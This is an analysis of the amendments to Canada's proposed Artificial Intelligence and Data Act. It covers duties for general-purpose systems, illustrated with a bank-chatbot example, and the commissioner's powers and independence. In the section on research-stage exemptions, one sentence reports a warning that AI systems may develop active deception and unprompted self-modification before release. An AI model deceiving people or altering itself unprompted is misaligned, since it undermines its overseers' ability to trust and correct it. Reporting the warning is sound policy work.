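Sookman (2023) wrote in *Government proposals to amend AIDA* on 12 November that the October outline did little to fix the bill's "structural defect", its reliance on future regulations. He kept this view after seeing the text of the amendments. Mondaq's *Amendments submitted regarding Canada's proposed artificial intelligence legislation*, however, credited the amendments with "much-needed clarity".

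Mondaq's verdict is right about coverage, where Scassa's phrase "almost a regulatory blank cheque" no longer applied. The most political question in the bill is which uses of AI deserve special rules, and Parliament would have voted on the answer. Cabinet could have changed the list afterwards, but only by starting from a public text and weighing stated factors.

The list fitted the duties better. But the broader its classes were, the more the act relied on regulations to separate serious uses from trivial ones, so the government's answer to the charge of vagueness made those regulations more important. Parliament could have kept some control in other ways. The Chamber wanted precise uses written into the act, with regulations only adding to them. Sookman wanted the act to set principles that all regulations had to follow, as a draft British bill did. Either change would have reduced the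 problem Scassa described without the fresh start she had recommended.

The schedule also weakened her warning that key parts of the act might never take effect. Because it listed the classes in the act itself, the high-impact category would have existed as soon as the definition came into force.

The warning still applied to products already on sale, though. The amendments gave their makers "until the day prescribed by regulation" to comply but set no deadline for cabinet to choose that day. If the Toronto company had launched its résumé ranker before section 10 came into force, it could have kept selling the same version without meeting that section's requirements until cabinet named a date.

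## Did the rules for general-purpose AI and the stronger commissioner close the gaps?

The amendments did more to fill gaps in companies' duties than to make the commissioner independent. A company releasing a general-purpose chatbot would have had to assess its risks, test its safeguards and hire an outside assessor, none of which the original bill clearly required. The AI and Data Commissioner would have gained strong powers to investigate, but would have remained an official of the minister's department.

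Scassa does not appear to have commented on the November text's separate duties for general-purpose systems, or on its rule for any AI system that people might mistake for a person. In March 2026 she told INDU that AIDA's up-front measures were "only for high-impact systems", according to openParliament's record. That is roughly true of the 2022 bill, but not of the November text.

In the same testimony, she pointed out that the minister's high-impact categories mostly covered uses that affect people directly, although industrial systems can also pose serious risks. The general-purpose rules would not have closed that gap, because a program that predicts equipment failures has only one purpose.

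### When the duties began

The amendments defined a general-purpose system as an AI system designed to be used, or adapted for use, in many fields and for many purposes, including purposes nobody had in mind during its development. If a system was both general-purpose and high-impact, both sets of duties applied.

Section 5.1 took design and development out of the act's scope. The act would have applied only to systems and models made available in international or interprovincial trade, and to the operation of systems used in that trade. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) said that companies would not have to demonstrate compliance during research and development, and that this matched the EU's AI Act.

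Companies would still have done much of the work in that period, since they had to finish their risk assessments and tests before the first release. But a laboratory could have experimented with a dangerous system for years without any obligations, as long as it neither released the system nor used it in trade. AI Governance and Safety Canada warned INDU that some capabilities, such as active deception and unprompted self-modification, are high-risk whatever the use and can appear at the research stage, a risk that section 5.1 did not address.

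### Who owed what

The original bill gave most duties to the "person responsible" for a system, a term that could cover its developer, seller and operator at once. Developers had complained that this made them answerable for what happened after a sale. The amendments divided the duties by role.

Under section 7, whoever first released a general-purpose system had to:

- set up measures concerning the data used to develop it
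- assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use
- set up safeguards against harm and biased output, and test them
- include features that let people oversee the system
- describe its capabilities, limitations and risks in plain language
- make best efforts to let the public recognise its output as AI-generated, either unaided or with free software
- have a qualified third party assess compliance with all of this.

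The data requirement was broader than the one it replaced, which had covered only anonymized data. This partly answers Scassa's complaint that AIDA's data rules were too narrow, though how fully would have depended on the regulations.

Surprisingly, the amendments would have required an independent assessment of a general-purpose chatbot before its launch, but not of high-impact systems such as software that helps police officers do their jobs. Annex B, ISED's guide to the amendments, doesn't explain the difference.

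Anyone who made a general-purpose system available also had to pass on or publish the plain-language description (section 8). Anyone who managed the system's operations had to keep assessing risks, retest the safeguards and have people oversee the system (section 8.2). Both needed a written accountability framework covering staff roles, training, data and risk management (section 12). The act also required records of most of this work.

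Annex B misdescribes the text in places. It assigns the published description to operators, but section 8 assigned it to whoever made the system available. It also lists reporting serious incidents among the section 7 duties, although only the operator had to report them.

### A chatbot at a bank

Suppose a Vancouver company builds a general-purpose chatbot and licenses it to a Toronto bank, which uses it on its website to answer questions from customers across the country. The amendments would have assigned duties roughly as follows.

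| Duty | Who owed it | Left to regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks, build safeguards and test them before release | Vancouver company | How to assess risks; what the safeguards must include |
| Obtain an outside assessment | Vancouver company | The assessor's qualifications and method |
| Make the chatbot's text identifiable as AI output | Vancouver company | Any measures beyond best efforts |
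| Supply or publish the plain-language description | Vancouver company to the bank; bank to the public | Extra content; time and manner of publication |
| Tell customers at once that they are talking to an AI system | Bank | Nothing |
| Monitor risks, retest safeguards and oversee the chatbot | Bank | How to do each of these |
| After serious harm, stop the chatbot until it is safer and report to the commissioner | Bank | Rules for the report |
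| Keep an accountability framework | Both | Details of its contents |

This is much clearer than the 2022 bill, under which the two companies could not have known whether the chatbot was covered. If the bank had reasonable grounds to believe that the Vancouver company had skipped any of the section 7 steps, it also had to make sure that they were done. That protects customers when a supplier is careless, though a bank may struggle to check the data behind a chatbot it did not build.

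If the Vancouver company hosted the chatbot on its own servers, both companies might have owed the operator's duties, because the amendments did not define what it meant to manage a system's operations. If the bank used the chatbot to decide who gets a loan, the system would probably have become high-impact under the services class, so sections 9 to 11 would also have applied. ISED expected suppliers to take measures against such uses that they did not intend.

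A larger gap concerned companies that supplied only a model. Section 7 applied to AI systems, and the amendments defined a machine learning model separately, as a digital representation of patterns in data. If the Vancouver company supplied only the model and the bank built its own chatbot around it, section 7 would seem to have applied to the bank. The model's developer had duties of its own, under section 9, only if it offered the model for use in a high-impact system. For an ordinary help-desk chatbot, the developer might have had no duties, even though it knew the most about the model.

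The amendments also raised the threshold for reporting from "material harm" in the original bill to serious harm, or safeguards that were failing to prevent it. ISED's examples of serious harm were death and bodily harm. If the chatbot misstated a mortgage penalty and cost a customer $8,000, the bank might not have had to report it. The act itself also didn't require the bank to tell the Vancouver company, which could have kept licensing the chatbot to other banks with the same fault.

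### Updates and regulations

Section 8.1 treated a significantly changed general-purpose system as a new one, so the section 7 duties applied again. ISED described the changes it had in mind as "so substantial" that they altered how a system met its obligations, but the text set a lower threshold. A change counted if it could create a different risk, could weaken a safeguard, or made the published description inaccurate. If the chatbot was described as unable to read bank statements and an upgrade let it read them, the Vancouver company would have needed another outside assessment, which is a heavy requirement for software that changes every few weeks.

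ISED said that the party in control of the change would be responsible. The text instead gave the duties to whoever first made the changed system available, which would usually be the same company. If the bank retrained the chatbot on its own mortgage documents and this created new risks, the bank would have taken on the section 7 duties when it put the new version online.

Section 10.2 worked in a similar way for high-impact systems, but also applied when the intended use moved to a different class or subclass. Neither section dealt with an all-purpose chatbot turned into a specialised loan screener, but section 10 would probably have covered the screener as a high-impact system when it was first released.

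Every paragraph in section 7 except the one on testing, eight of the nine, referred to regulations. Sookman wrote that regulations were to establish all the key obligations for general-purpose systems, high-impact systems and models. He overstated this slightly, because the bank's duty to identify the chatbot as an AI system was complete as written, and the duty to make best efforts on labelling could have worked without further rules, even though ISED admitted that watermarking was still "a work in progress". He was right about the method and depth of risk assessment, which matter more, and so was Scassa in her original complaint.

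General-purpose systems already on the market got the same open-ended grace period as high-impact ones. By November 2023, these systems included the chatbots that had prompted the new rules. A system that received a major update would have lost the grace period, because section 8.1 made the updated version a new system.

### What the commissioner could do

Under the 2022 bill, the commissioner had only the powers the minister chose to delegate. The amendments gave the commissioner the investigative powers directly and added several new ones.

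The commissioner could demand a company's accountability framework without suspecting a breach, then offer guidance or recommend corrections. The section 14 power to check a company's own classification also covered general-purpose systems and models intended for high-impact systems. Balsillie and colleagues objected that this power was limited to classification, and suggested widening it to include a prohibition on unacceptable uses.

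The biggest change was to audits. The commissioner could have conducted an audit instead of only ordering the company to arrange one, and the company would not have had to pay for the commissioner's audit. The commissioner could have entered any place except a home, used its computers, copied data, removed items and tested the AI system. The commissioner could have inspected private premises remotely only with the knowledge of the owner or person in charge. At the Toronto bank, an auditor could have asked the chatbot questions to see whether it treated customers differently by sex or race.

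The amendments partly answered Scassa's complaint that oversight was reactive. The commissioner still needed reasonable grounds for an audit, but those grounds could now be that a company was "likely to contravene" the rules, so the commissioner could act before a breach. Oversight became more reactive in one respect, because the new section 13 replaced the power to demand basic records with one that covered only the accountability framework. The commissioner would generally have needed grounds for an audit to see the results of the bank's safety tests.

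The amendments would also have let regulators share information more freely. The original bill already allowed the commissioner to share findings with some of them, and the amendments added the main financial regulators and the ministers of health and transport. A new section 26.1 would have let most of these bodies send information back. If customers had complained about the chatbot to the Financial Consumer Agency, for example, the agency could have passed the evidence to the commissioner. Section 33.1 would have allowed the commissioner to make arrangements to help these regulators with AI. Existing regulators would have gained information and assistance, but not the extra money and authority that Scassa had proposed.

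The November amendments did not change the part of the bill on administrative penalties, so it was still unclear, as Scassa had noted, who would decide to impose them.

### Who the commissioner answered to

Scassa objected mainly to the commissioner's position. In her 2023 article, she wrote that the commissioner, whose role was to assist the minister, had "no independence" and would lack security of tenure. She pointed out that other federal commissioners have their own agencies and statutory powers. The minister and the commissioner both belonged to a department whose job is to support innovation and economic development, and the same people would make policy and enforce it. She gave little weight to the bill's advisory committee because the bill did not fix its membership or require it to report, and the minister could choose whether to publish its advice.

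ISED acknowledged in Annex B that people had raised this conflict of interest. It replied that the commissioner would now carry out key functions independently, and it referred to an earlier plan for a centre of expertise "structurally separated" from the department's other work. The text of the amendments did not include that separation.

The minister would still have chosen the commissioner from the department's senior officials. The amendments gave the commissioner no fixed term and no protection against removal. They also allowed the post to stay empty, in which case the minister would exercise all of the commissioner's powers.

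Under section 15.1, if the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds, the commissioner had to refuse and explain the refusal in writing. This would have made it harder for a minister to harass a company, but it would not have stopped a minister from discouraging an audit of a company the department was promoting, which was closer to Scassa's concern. The commissioner also had to publish an annual report, but the report did not have to cover investigations that never began.

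The commissioner's stronger investigative powers didn't close the most important gap, because the minister kept the power to order a remedy. Suppose the department had invested in the Vancouver company as a national champion, and the commissioner found that its chatbot was unsafe. The commissioner could have written a damning audit report, but only the minister could have ordered the company to fix or withdraw the chatbot.

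Sookman, whose other criticisms often matched those of business, wrote that the amendments did "nothing" to make the commissioner independent of ISED. That is accurate except for section 15.1 and the annual report. On 7 December, a witness at the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023) compared ISED to nuclear agencies that both promote and regulate their industry. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s largely because those two roles conflicted.

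The government's fullest recorded reply came in October 2023, before the text of the amendments. A senior official, speaking anonymously to Hemmadi, said that not all regulators answer to Parliament and gave the commissioners of competition and patents as examples of regulators tied to ISED. The official added that the arrangement would keep the enforcer close to ongoing policy work on AI.

The first point is true, but the examples don't help the government much. Cabinet appoints both commissioners. The patent commissioner mainly decides on patent applications, which is a different job from investigating companies that the department wants to see grow. The competition commissioner is a better comparison, but has to ask a tribunal for most remedies in contested civil cases, so the minister does not decide whether a company must change its conduct. AIDA's commissioner would have been freer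 in one respect, since the Competition Act lets the minister direct the competition commissioner to open an inquiry.

The argument for keeping the enforcer close to the people drafting regulations is stronger. It fits Scassa's own idea of agile regulation, because the enforcer could quickly tell the drafters what was failing. But this requires good communication, and the minister doesn't need to control the enforcer to achieve that. Her article gives the example of the regulatory sandboxes that data protection authorities run in Britain and Norway.

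No known statement by Scassa specifically discusses the amended commissioner. The closest is her remark to INDU in March 2026 that the bill provided for "limited and predominantly light-touch oversight". "Light-touch" is hard to defend as a description of the audit powers in the November text, but it is a fairer description of an arrangement in which the minister could decide that nothing further needed to be done.

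Christelle Tessono told INDU that the new investigative powers were "far from enough" and asked for cabinet to appoint the commissioner, according to openparliament.ca. That would have given the AIDA commissioner the same kind of appointment as the two commissioners the government had cited in its defence. It would not have made the commissioner fully independent, because cabinet also has an interest in promoting AI. A fixed term, removal only for cause and the power to issue remedial orders would have done more.
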